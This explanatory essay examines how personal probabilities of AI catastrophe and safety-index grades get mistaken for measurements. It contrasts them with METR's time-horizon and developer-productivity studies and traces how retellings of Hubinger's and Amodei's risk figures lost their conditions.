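# How numbers that record a judgement about AI risk get mistaken for measurements

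## What separates a judgement from a measurement

People often use numbers to argue about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). Researchers state a probability that AI will wipe out humanity, survey teams publish the median of many such probabilities, nonprofits grade the companies that build AI systems, and other bodies rank countries by how well prepared they are. Most of these figures record somebody's judgement, but in print they look just like figures obtained by counting or timing, and readers often mistake them for measurements.

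Two figures from 2026 are examples. In September, Evan Hubinger, who leads the Alignment Science team at the AI company Anthropic, put the odds of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. In July, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gave an AI company a safety score of 2.66 on a scale from 0 to 4.0.

Hubinger formed a view and put a figure on it. Axios wrote that AI researchers "calculate" the risk of extinction, but the article describes no calculation by Hubinger. More work went into the 2.66. Seven experts read a file of evidence on each company and gave letter grades, which the institute turned into numbers and averaged. Neither figure came from an instrument, a count or a trial.

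### Two definitions

A measurement is a number obtained by a stated procedure that other people can repeat on the same object with the same, or nearly the same, result. When a post office clerk weighs a parcel, the parcel is the object, the procedure is to put it on a zeroed scale and read the display, and the unit is the gram. The clerk at the next counter gets almost the same weight, and the maker of the scale states how large the error can be. Without that error limit, nobody could tell whether two parcels that read 410 and 412 grams really differ in weight.

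A judgement number records what a person or a panel thinks, and another careful person with the same evidence could fairly set it differently. Two researchers who have read the same papers might put an AI risk at 10% and 2% without either having made a mistake. But if two clerks weigh the same object and get 410 grams and 530 grams, somebody has made a mistake or a scale is broken.

Judgement numbers are opinions, but they still have some value. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out that there is little empirical evidence on AI catastrophe, and that expert opinion may be the best evidence available.

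### What "20%" reports

Hubinger's figure is a credence, which is a person's degree of belief in a claim, written as a probability. One traditional way to define a credence is by the bets a person considers fair. Someone with a credence of 20% in rain tomorrow regards 20 cents as a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains. Nobody could collect on a ticket for human extinction, so a bet gives people little incentive to be accurate about that risk. A credence that AI will cause a catastrophe such as extinction is nicknamed p(doom), though the event, the period and the conditions vary from speaker to speaker.

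A figure of 20% can be a frequency or a credence, which is a degree of confidence. A doctor who says that 20% of patients get headaches from a drug can count patients. Axios reports that Elon Musk has put the risk from AI as high as 20%. That figure describes his confidence, since there is no set of planets that built advanced AI in which to count extinctions. A weather forecaster's 20% is also a credence, but anyone can compare a few hundred such forecasts with the weather that followed, and nobody can do that for human extinction.

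A single probability also hides how much of the doubt comes from ignorance. CSET illustrates this with a six-sided die of which the roller has seen three faces, one with a star and two blank. From those faces, 1/3 is a reasonable estimate of the chance of rolling a star. But the roller knows of only one star among the six faces, so the evidence supports a confidence of only 1/6, which CSET calls Belief. The roller can rule out only the two blank faces, so the chance could be as high as 4/6, which CSET calls Plausibility. The gap between Belief and Plausibility comes from the unseen faces and would close if the roller could see the whole die. CSET argues that AI risk is like a die with most of its faces unseen.

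### Grades and the size of a step

Letter grades for safety form an ordinal scale, which ranks things without fixing the distances between them. On an interval scale, equal steps stand for equal differences. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) gives the example of the Celsius scale, where each extra degree is the same increase in temperature.

Averaging letter grades requires treating the steps between them as equal. The Future of Life Institute follows the convention of American universities and converts A, B, C, D and F into 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, so moving from F to D adds as much as moving from B to A. If one company gets two Bs and its rival gets an A and a D, the first company ranks higher, with an average of 3.0 against 2.5. If an A counted for 6 instead of 4, the letters would keep their order, but the rival's average would rise to 3.5 and it would rank first. The letters don't determine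 which conversion is right. The usual one is easy to read because it is familiar, but familiarity is little reason to trust the second decimal place of an average.

Besides grades, three kinds of judgement number recur in the debate. A personal probability is one person's estimate. A survey figure or pooled forecast combines many people's probabilities into one, usually their median or mean. An index combines several indicators using weights that somebody chose, and the closely related symbolic clock expresses a committee's opinion as minutes before midnight. Most of these numbers involve arithmetic that can be repeated, which causes some of the confusion. Anyone with the answers to a survey can recompute the median, which is a sound measurement of what the respondents said but still a judgement about the future they were asked to imagine.

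### A measurement with choices inside it

The difference between a judgement and a measurement is one of degree. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, publishes a figure called the time horizon, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). It is the length of task, in the time a human expert needs, at which an AI model has an even chance of success. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that by November 2026 public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months.

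METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method METR used before the November update. METR pays skilled professionals to do the tasks against the clock and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It runs each AI model several times on each task, and a program scores the result as pass or fail. METR then fits a curve for the chance of success p on a task that takes a human time t:

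p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

The fit gives two numbers for each model. β sets how steeply the probability of success, p, falls as task length, t, increases, and h is the horizon. When t equals h, the exponent is zero, so p is one half. The object, procedure, unit and error are all specified, and the 50% is based on runs that can be counted.

No fact about the model favours a 50% success threshold over an 80% one. The same curve gives a horizon for 80% success, h × (1/4)^(1/β). For Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model of early 2026, METR (2026) estimated in a March note that the 50% horizon was about 12 hours, and its figures imply an 80% horizon of little more than one hour. METR does have practical reasons for not going up to 99%, which would take many more tasks.

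The tasks are a choice too, and the METR note treats them as the main source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction. Some of the human times used in the measurement are also judgements. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, count 228 tasks in the suite METR used until the November update, and for 29% of them an expert's estimate replaces a usable timing. METR's own check suggests that 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12 hours literally. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, which allows for chance in which tasks and runs went into the test. The November update also added open-ended work, which METR's staff sometimes scored themselves. They judged none of the evaluations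 that AI models designed for them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

The problem of scale types also applies to time horizons, because hours are a good scale for time but not necessarily for ability. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI models, so moving from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold jumps. Time horizons also do not transfer directly to ordinary work. Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that horizons on real tasks inside OpenAI and Google are 33 and 41 times shorter at 80% success, although his comparison uses values extrapolated from another index, not METR's own results.

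### One quantity, judged and measured

A judgement and a measurement of the same quantity are rarely available together. METR produced both in a trial of whether AI tools speed up programmers, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). The 16 developers brought 246 real tasks from software projects they had worked on for five years on average. For each task, the developer forecast how long it would take with AI and without. A simulated coin flip then decided whether AI tools were allowed, and the developer did the work and recorded the time. The quantity being judged and measured was the average time with AI allowed divided by the average time without it, minus one, so a negative value means time saved.

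The table compares the guesses with the recorded times. Its last two rows come from a follow-up that METR (2026) began in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the original group. Ranges are confidence intervals.

| Source of the figure | Kind | Change in time with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 34 economists, forecasting the result | judgement | −39% |
| 54 machine-learning experts, forecasting the result | judgement | −38% |
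| The 16 developers, before the tasks | judgement | −24% |
| The 16 developers, after the study | judgement | −20% |
| Recorded times, early 2025 | measurement | +19% (+2% to +39%) |
| Recorded times, late 2025, returning developers | measurement | −18% (−38% to +9%) |
| Recorded times, late 2025, new developers | measurement | −4% (−15% to +9%) |

The developers' forecasts of how long a task would take correlated with the actual times at about 0.6. But they were wrong about how AI affected those times, and weeks of using the tools hardly changed their minds.

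The measurement has weaknesses too. The developers reported their own times, with screen recordings as a partial check. The raw difference between the two groups of tasks was 34%, which fell to 19% after Becker and colleagues adjusted for the slightly harder tasks that had been randomly assigned to the AI group. Still, it is much easier to record correctly that a job took 90 minutes than to estimate how long it would have taken otherwise, and the trial used random assignment to make that comparison. The result covers experienced developers working on large, familiar projects with the tools of early 2025, and Becker and colleagues warn against generalising further.

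METR calls the data from the follow-up an unreliable signal. Between 30% and 50% of developers said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, and some who ran several AI agents at once could not report their time properly. METR thinks the true saving was probably larger than the table shows. Although the result is a measurement, people have since misread it in both directions. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, describes posts that presented it as a demonstrated 18% productivity boost. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, calls the estimate for the original group "essentially unchanged", although it had gone from 19% more time to 18% less.

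Workers' estimates of how much AI speeds them up have meanwhile grown. In METR's (2026) survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, the median answer was that AI made them three times as fast. AI tools had improved a lot by then, so a large gain is believable. But METR warns that such answers may not match reality, citing the gap of 40 percentage points between estimated and measured speedup in its own trial. METR's staff, who know about that gap, reported smaller gains in the value of their work than any other group.

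### Three questions for any figure

A measurement depends on what is observed, so it can contradict what people expected. In the developer trial, almost everyone expected time savings, but the recorded times showed a loss. Hubinger could have said 5% or 30% without contradicting any observation. The safety grades lie somewhere between, since a reviewer would struggle to justify top marks for a company with no published safety plan.

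Errors are easier to find in a measurement than in a judgement. In March 2026 METR corrected an error in its curve fitting, which lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, according to the METR note. The error was in a formula, and METR publishes its data and analysis code, so outsiders can look for others. A credence about extinction has no such formula to check, and humanity's survival over the next ten years would still be compatible with "more than 10%".

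One test of a measurement is whether a second team would get the same result. Second teams have tried this with time horizons, and some of Nguyen and Fithian's estimates fall outside METR's intervals. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, but that a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. The growth rate is therefore more robust than any single horizon. A second team cannot try to reproduce METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. For a personal probability, the obvious test is to ask someone else who knows the field. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Axios 25% in 2025,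 but he was giving the chance that things go "really, really badly", which need not mean extinction.

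## Why a number loses its author as it is repeated

Amodei's 25% makes sense only with the words that accompanied it, but a headline can print the figure alone, and the next writer may work from the headline. Historians and sociologists have studied similar losses of context since the 1950s, in laboratories, government agencies and missile programmes. Few of them had AI in mind, so their explanations need testing before anyone applies them to AI. The most useful explanations predict where context should be lost and where it should survive, because evidence from the debate on AI risk could then show that they are wrong.

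### The evidence stays behind

James March and Herbert Simon, who studied decision-making in organisations, described the basic process in *Organizations* (1958) and called it uncertainty absorption. Somebody draws a conclusion from evidence, then passes on the conclusion without the evidence. One of their examples is turning questionnaires into printed statistical tables. The people who edit the answers make decisions that a reader of the table never sees. The reader can check whether the columns add up, but otherwise has to trust the editors or do without the table.

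The Future of Life Institute does similar editing when it averages its reviewers' letter grades for AI safety. Grey and Segerie (2025) reprint the averages from summer 2025 in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter from the French Center for AI Safety. The best company scored 1.0, a D, in the category "existential safety". In their caption, Grey and Segerie present the scores as showing how prepared the companies are for extreme risks, and add that there is clearly "a preparedness gap". They don't mention the reviewers there, so the reviewers' opinion that the companies' plans were poor, which may well be right, reads as a fact about the companies.

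If March and Simon are right, readers should lose track of a figure's author more easily when the evidence isn't passed on with it, which fits what has happened with AI numbers. Outsiders could recompute METR's time horizons from its published data. Grey and Segerie also list a p(doom) of 10–20% for Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel-winning AI researcher, but they credit their whole list to Wikipedia, the campaign group PauseAI and a survey of experts. A reader who wants Hinton's reasons has to trace them from those sources. Uncertainty absorption explains more of the AI cases than any of the other accounts, but we can't use it to tell which summaries will mislead, because every summary leaves something out.

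The anthropologist Sally Engle Merry studied what goes into an indicator before anyone collects evidence. One of her cases in *The Seductions of Quantification* (2016) is the US State Department's yearly report on human trafficking. The report sorts countries into tiers by what their governments do about trafficking, including how they prosecute it, and not by how much trafficking there is. Merry argued that this builds in the theory that trafficking is a crime for police and courts to stop. Someone who traced trafficking to poverty or migration rules would have chosen other indicators, but readers can't tell from the tier alone that this choice was made.

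The safety index also rests on a theory. Under existential safety, a company's technical safety research counts in its favour, but a critic who believes that such research mostly helps companies build stronger models sooner would score it differently. One indicator under information sharing concerns cooperation with the index itself. Merry's point applies to any index, since somebody has to choose the indicators, so a reader can use it to decide where to look but can predict little from it. The theory need not be hidden, though, and Grey and Segerie print the names of the indicators right under the grades.

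A probability can also rest on an unstated theory. In *AI going rogue?* (2025), Bareis, Ackerl and Heil review the tacit assumptions behind claims that AI threatens humanity's existence. They would rather have regulators look at how AI is embedded in society than at the worst imaginable outcome, which is itself a theory about where harm comes from.

### From "she thinks" to "it is"

The closest study of how wording changes comes from a hormone laboratory. For *Laboratory Life* (1979), Latour and Woolgar observed Roger Guillemin's group at the Salk Institute in California as an anthropologist would. They noticed that much of the scientists' work went into changing the status of sentences. Writing that a hormone's structure "was reported to be X" is different from writing that it is X. Latour and Woolgar called the extra words modalities. Their chapter *An Anthropologist Visits the Laboratory*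 sorts statements into five types by the modalities they carry. The right-hand column below applies these types to an invented figure for AI risk.

| Type | Form of the statement | An invented AI example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A speculation, often in conversation or at the end of a paper | "If you made me guess, one in ten." |
| 2 | A claim with remarks on the state of the evidence | "One in ten seems about right, though there is little to go on." |
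| 3 | A statement credited to a source | "She puts the risk at one in ten." |
| 4 | The bare statement, as in a textbook | "The risk is one in ten." |
| 5 | Something so familiar that nobody says it | A budget that assumes a one-in-ten risk without mentioning it |

The scientists wanted colleagues to repeat their claims as type 4. One of the laboratory's papers reported that a synthetic hormone worked as well in rats as the natural one, and Latour and Woolgar followed this paper through 62 citations in 53 later papers. Of these, 31 used the conclusion as a fact in their introductions. Eight followed its suggestion for further work, four confirmed the result with new data, and one questioned a test behind one of its figures.

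The claim lost its qualifiers, but other laboratories had checked it in the meantime. It is reasonable to drop "reported to be" after several teams get the same result, and knowledge generally becomes established in this way. A credence about extinction cannot be confirmed by repeating an experiment, so there is no similar justification for dropping its qualifiers.

Grey and Segerie's appendix on p(doom) contains several of these forms close together. They define p(doom) as a subjective probability, then write in the next sentence that the term has become "a serious metric" which researchers, policymakers and industry leaders use to express their assessments. A paragraph later they concede that no standard method exists for calculating it. They then list 12 people with their figures, from 0% for the investor Marc Andreessen to 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy.

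All 12 figures in the list still have a name beside them, which is not quite what Latour and Woolgar's scheme would suggest. People tend to keep the name when they repeat a personal probability, because a famous name is the reason for quoting it, but they more easily lose the conditions attached to it. The list doesn't say when each person gave the figure, which event they meant or what period it covered. Grey and Segerie warn below the list that definitions differ and that many experts give no timeframe, but anyone who copies only the list leaves out that warning too.

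Latour and Woolgar also saw how scientists come to treat several similar results as evidence of a real object. The scientists sometimes dismissed a peak on a chart as noise, but if the same peak appeared again under independent conditions, they said that a substance was there. A column of 12 percentages can look like repeated readings of this sort, but these range from 0% to 99.9%, so they are not similar results. Grey and Segerie use them to argue that the risk deserves serious attention because knowledgeable people are worried. That is a fair argument from opinion, and it doesn't depend on calling the percentages a "metric".

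Latour and Woolgar admitted that naming a source can weaken a claim, by reminding the reader that a person made it, or support a claim that would otherwise stand alone. "Hinton puts it at 10–20%" can mean that this is only Hinton's view or that even Hinton is worried. Grammar alone doesn't show which is meant, so counting the names in a text is a poor test of whether its readers see a judgement.

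### One scale for unlike things

In *Commensuration as a Social Process* (1998), the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Mitchell Stevens use "commensuration" to mean turning different qualities into a common measure. This makes options comparable, but it leaves out whatever does not fit the scale. Espeland had studied plans for an Arizona dam that would have flooded land belonging to the Yavapai. Officials could enter the land as one cost among others when comparing options, but the Yavapai refused to treat it as something with a price because they regarded it as part of who they were.

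In 2022 the Future Fund, a charitable fund that the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried financed until his exchange went bankrupt, published its own estimates about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms humans at most tasks. It estimated that if somebody built AGI by 2070, there was a 15% chance that humanity would go extinct or "drastically curtail its future potential" through losing control of it. The fund offered $500,000 for any published analysis that moved this figure down to 7% or up to 35%. It therefore valued arguments about machine goals and arguments about human institutions in the same way, by how many percentage points they shifted the fund's opinion.

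The 15% combines two outcomes that many people would want to keep apart, extinction and a badly reduced future. It is also conditional on AGI arriving by 2070. The fund put the chance of AGI at 20% by 2043 and 60% by 2100, so its chance for 2070 must have been somewhere in between. Multiplying by 15% gives a chance of between 3% and 9% that AGI arrives by 2070 and the catastrophe follows. A writer who repeats "15%" without the condition overstates that chance by at least two thirds, and may make it five times as large.

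But the fund labelled the figures as its current position and invited strangers to change its mind. Commensuration, which means putting unlike things on one scale, makes a figure easy to compare and repeat, and the details can be lost later. It can therefore make it easier for a figure to lose its author without causing that loss, though this explanation is only suggestive for AI risk.

### Who wants the number, and who trusts it

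The historian Theodore Porter concluded in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) that officials turn to numbers to win trust where their personal authority is weak. His best-known case is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which planned dams and flood defences. Railways, power companies and rival agencies attacked its projects. The Corps could not simply ask these critics to trust its engineers, so over several decades it developed strict rules for weighing costs against benefits. The state engineers of France, an elite with a more secure position, also made calculations but kept more room for discretion.

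*Epistemic Power, Objectivity and Gender in AI Ethics Labor* (2024) supports this. It draws on 75 interviews with technologists, including researchers, developers and activists, at a time when outsiders were attacking AI ethics as an obstacle to progress. Some practitioners turned to numbers, as the Corps had when it was under attack, and to automation and scholarly authority. They gained some legitimacy, while those who argued from lived experience did not.

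Porter's argument explains p(doom) less well. Newspapers print Hinton's figure because it is his, so the number gets its authority from him. The people who exchange such figures most readily also often know and trust one another. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), which proposes a code of conduct for the field, describes a community that relies heavily on trust and reputation. Porter's account implies that such a group should have little need for numbers, yet forecasting is one of its main activities. His explanation fits panels and indices better, because the people who produce them have to persuade strangers. It may also apply once a personal figure reaches government. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that an estimate of 10% over a few decades would obviously make the issue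 a top priority.

In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), Donald MacKenzie studied nuclear missile guidance and the figures for how close a missile would land to its target. The people who produced those figures knew the weaknesses of the tests. People who supported the missile programme but did none of the testing had fewer doubts, and people committed to a rival weapon, such as the bomber, had many. Uncertainty was therefore high among those closest to the work, lower among those further away, and high again among those furthest from it. *The Certainty Trough* (MacKenzie, 1998) uses this pattern to argue against the expectation that the people closest to a technology trust it most.

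The same curve is easy to find in AI, but anyone can assemble one from four examples chosen to fit it. Close to the numbers, Cotra doubts the 12-hour horizon from inside METR, and somebody writing on behalf of the Future Fund, in a comment on the blogger Trevor Klee's newsletter, doubted that 20 postdocs could put the fund's estimates on a solid footing in six months. At a middle distance, Grey and Segerie call p(doom) a serious metric, though their own caveats make them a poor fit for the confident middle. Further out, Narayanan and Kapoor reject such forecasts altogether.

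Personal probabilities don't fit MacKenzie's curve at all. Yampolskiy produced the 99.9% himself, and it leaves little room for doubt. The curve also assumes that producers are the best judges of their own figures, which later work on climate models has questioned. Testing the curve on AI would mean asking people at different distances from a figure's production how far off they think it could be. Until someone does that, the curve is only a suggestion about whom to ask for a second opinion.

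### A study of the AI safety community

These accounts come from other fields, but Shazeda Ahmed, a researcher on technology and society, and four colleagues studied the people who produce many of the AI figures. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), they ask how this community forms and sustains itself. They use "epistemic culture" to mean a group's shared values and its ways of producing knowledge. This culture's roots include effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and longtermism, which gives great weight to the far future.

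Ahmed and colleagues analysed four places where the community works: web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. Ahmed told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that the project began in 2022, when Bankman-Fried's money was giving a small, close-knit group a sudden boost. They mainly argue that building the community and producing its knowledge reinforce each other, and that members carry its ideas into companies, universities and government. If so, a policymaker may get the same figure from several sources that look independent but are not.

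Ahmed also discusses numbers in interviews, which draw partly on a separate Princeton CITP project about how alignment researchers work. In the Overthink podcast episode *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, she describes polling organisations within the AI safety community that produce statistics on how many people believe AI will kill everyone, and pass them to the media and policymakers. She adds that older institutions with other views have always done the same. In UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, she estimates that "something like a fifth" of recent names on *Time* magazine's list of influential people in AI come from AI safety, and fears that readers take their views for the field's consensus. Her estimate is also a judgement, because it depends on who counts as part of AI safety.

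Ahmed and colleagues chose not to examine neighbouring communities in depth, so they cannot show that AI safety researchers reinforce one another's claims more than climate scientists or AI ethicists do. Jenna Burrell, an editor of the journal issue in which the study appeared, told Hendrix that the contributors had reviewed one another's papers, many of which had been hard to publish elsewhere. Ahmed is also an open critic who speaks of "speculative fears" and hype. None of this refutes the description of the community, but a sympathetic outsider might have stressed other things. The project also maps where claims circulate, rather than following one number as people repeat it.

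Latour and Woolgar followed one claim, and their 62 citations are the only count of repetitions in any of these works. Those citations come from a single paper out of a single laboratory in the 1970s. The other scholars picked cases because something interesting had happened in them. Such cases can show that a mechanism exists, but not how common it is. To find out how often AI figures lose their conditions, somebody would have to draw a random sample of published figures and follow each one through its repetitions, including those that kept their conditions.

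It is harder still to tell why a condition went missing, because the omission looks the same whether a writer was short of space, copied a careless source or wanted to alarm or reassure people. Porter could not observe how the history of the Corps would have differed if the railways had been friendlier. Researchers could run an experiment in which they send journalists two versions of a press release, one with the condition in the same sentence as the number and one with it two paragraphs later, and compare the resulting articles. The historical studies provide a basis for good guesses about the results.

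### Kent's case for numbers

Most of these scholars are wary of numbers, but Sherman Kent, a historian who led the office that wrote the CIA's national estimates, came to favour them after a verbal estimate was misunderstood. In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), he recalls a 1951 estimate that called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". When a State Department official asked him what the phrase meant, Kent put the odds at about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official was startled, because he and his colleagues had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds.

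Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the text with him for their odds, which ranged from 20–80 to 80–20. They had all signed the same sentence while disagreeing about whether an attack was likely, and nobody had noticed until Kent asked for figures. Uncertainty absorption had happened here without any number, because the phrase hid the differing judgements of the people who wrote it.

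Kent proposed tying words to ranges, so that "probable" would mean about 75%, give or take 12 points. He distinguished such figures from measurements. The same essay opens with a briefing on an aerial photograph, where the length of a runway is a fact and the claim that the airfield is "almost certainly" military is a judgement. Some colleagues, whom Kent called the poets, resisted the scheme. His story is also a single case, and we cannot tell from the peace that followed whose odds were best. Experiments have since tested how readers interpret numbers and words.

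Ezra Karger, an economist who studies forecasts of existential risk, defends such forecasts in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. He argues that decision-makers already rely on forecasts, their own and other people's, without spelling them out, though he does not think forecasting should be the only approach. Issues in Science and Technology's *Communicating Uncertainty* argues that if experts don't say how strong the evidence is, decision-makers must guess, and the experts are to blame if the guess is wrong.

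*Stripped of all AI-centred argumentation, the reply is left mostly empty*, a page on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes a defence of the Forecasting Research Institute that praises forecasting as a way to get "specific and accountable beliefs". The defence also says that the institute's work has informed AI companies' safety policies and senior US security officials, but that it cannot make many of the details public. Kent's odds were accountable because the official knew whose they were and which event they concerned. When a p(doom) is repeated without its event and date, it is no longer specific enough for anyone to hold its author to it.

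## Tracing a quoted figure back to its source

A reader can often recover a missing event or date, because most quoted figures began as something a person said or wrote in public. The reader needs to find that first statement, note what was said with the number, and compare each later version with it. This may take ten minutes for a recent social media post, or an afternoon for an older figure that has been repeated in podcasts, lists and reports. Sometimes the earliest statement the reader can find contains no number.

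### Six things to record

Start from the version at hand and follow its link or citation, then the link on that page, until the trail reaches the speaker's own words in a recording, a transcript or a signed text. Copy out the figure exactly, including any "about" or "more than". Then record six things:

1. the speaker, and whether they spoke for themselves or for an organisation
2. the date
3. the event, in the speaker's words, with the question if somebody asked one
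4. the period in which the event would happen
5. the conditions, such as "if somebody builds AGI"
6. how the speaker reached the figure

The date matters because people change their minds. A mid-2025 copy of Wikipedia's article *P(doom)* lists Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, at more than 80%, and notes that his figure had been about 20% two years earlier.

Readers who aren't told how a speaker reached a figure tend to supply their own explanation. Valentine (2026), in *Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"*, argues that people assume an expert's percentage came from a well-understood procedure because the percentages they usually see, in rain forecasts, surgery odds and polls, come from such procedures. An AI researcher who says "a 20% chance" may mean little more than "unlikely, but far from impossible".

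The forum post *Geoffrey Hinton—Full “not inconceivable” quote* is a good example of a completed trace. News articles had quoted Hinton as saying it was "not inconceivable" that AI would wipe out humanity. The post gives the interviewer's question, Hinton's answer and the timestamp in the recording. The interviewer had asked for a number. Hinton declined to give one, laughing and saying that it was between "naught percent and 100 percent", and then said it was "not inconceivable".

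### Hubinger's post and its retellings

Hubinger's "more than 10%" is a good figure to trace first because the original post is short and public. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher leaving Anthropic, wrote on X that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026) reproduces the whole post. That copy is dated 9 September, probably because of a time zone difference.

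Hubinger was speaking for himself about the death of all humans by September 2036. He stated no condition or method in the post. Read strictly, "it" could mean either that AI kills everyone or only that it becomes able to, because the previous sentence contains "could", but nearly everyone took him to mean that AI kills everyone.

The table compares the post with four retellings. In one, *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) tells readers to ignore such numbers. In another, *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, Chen (2026) covers the story for a small AI news site.

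| | Hubinger's post | Axios | Maxwell, first sentence | Shendruk | Chen, headline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figure | more than 10% | over 10% | 10% | more than 10% | 10% |
| Speaker | Hubinger, personally | Hubinger, "in his view" | Hubinger | Hubinger | Coxon |
| Date | 8 September 2026 | "this week" | not given | "last week" | not given |
| Event | AI kills all humans | human extinction | AI could "kill all humans" | AI destroys us | AI kills us |
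| Period | next decade | next decade | "in the future" | by 2030 | by 2030 |
| Conditions | none stated | none | "without proper safeguards" | none | none |
| How reached | not stated | researchers "calculate" the risk | not stated | nothing "measured or calculated" | not stated |

Axios and Shendruk disagree about the last row, and the post supports neither of them. Hubinger may have worked through a model or had a hunch, and a careful writer can say only that he gave no method. That same week, Scribner (2026) had written in Axios, in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, that there is no scientific way to determine the odds. Other writers still used "calculate", whether they picked it up from earlier coverage or chose it independently. In *Welcome to the P(Doom) Economy*, an alarmed piece, Winnerman (2026) writes that the builders of AI are "already" calculating the odds that it destroys humanity.

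Shendruk quotes the post correctly but restates it a few lines later as a chance of destruction "by 2030". That date probably comes from Coxon's "end of the decade", which sounds like Hubinger's "next decade" but ends about six years sooner. If the risk were the same every year, a 10% chance over ten years would mean only about 4% by the end of 2030, and a 10% chance by the end of 2030 would mean about 22% over the full ten years. Shendruk wanted to show that the number is meaningless, but accidentally made the risk sound roughly twice as high. Hubinger never said how the risk was spread over the decade, so nobody can work out his figure for 2030 from the post.

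Chen's headline attributes both Hubinger's percentage and Coxon's deadline to Coxon, merging the two posts into a claim that neither man made. The summary under the headline attributes both correctly, but anyone who shares only the headline repeats the error.

Other retellings changed less. The News International's *Anthropic researchers warn 'AI could kill all humans'* (2026) has "within the decade" under the headline and the correct "within the next decade" in the first paragraph. The summary of Brown's *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* (2026) also has "within the decade", but it drops the probability and says only that AI "could exterminate humanity". The headline and summary of CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) leave out the period. Wright's sceptical article, *'P(doom)' Is Just Vibes Masquerading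 as Science* (2026), keeps the figure and the period but says that Hubinger "confidently declared" it, although Hubinger's wording was "I personally think".

Lack of space is a poor excuse for some of these omissions. The full headline of Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* also gives the ten-year period and the speaker, although the article then calls the opinion a "revelation". The first sentence of the BBC's report, quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026), includes "he believes", the figure, the event and the period. The report adds that Hubinger thought the risk from current models was low and that he did not explain how extinction would happen, which is the closest any of the coverage comes to describing a method.

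### What Amodei's 25% was about

Amodei's 25% comes from an on-stage interview in Washington in September 2025, which Axios reported in *Amodei on AI* (2025). Jim VandeHei, the head of Axios, asked for his p(doom). Amodei said "I really hate that term", then gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well". Axios defined p(doom) for its readers as the chance that AI destroys humanity.

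It is safer to read Amodei's 25% as covering all the very bad outcomes, and he has not said how much of it is extinction. Someone who lists it as an extinction estimate could reply that he answered the question he was asked, but he rejected the term first. His two chances also add up to 100%. If "really, really badly" meant only extinction, every other outcome, including a permanent dictatorship run with AI, would have to count as going really, really well, which he can hardly have meant.

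The older range of 10–25%, which many lists still carry, has the same problem. The copy of Wikipedia's table cites a tweet by the podcaster Liron Shapira about what Amodei said. The original source is a 2023 interview on Logan Bartlett's podcast, where Amodei spoke of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation and included people and states misusing AI. Wright and Shendruk both define p(doom) as extinction and then give Amodei's 10–25% as an example. Scribner correctly gives the range for "a catastrophic outcome".

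In September 2026, Axios kept the words "really, really badly" but presented them as an echo of Hubinger's position on extinction. An accurate quotation can therefore seem to describe a different event because of the context around it. Windows Central turned the 25% into a chance of "AI dooming us all", in an article whose web address links the same 25% to job losses.

### Hinton's range and his caveat

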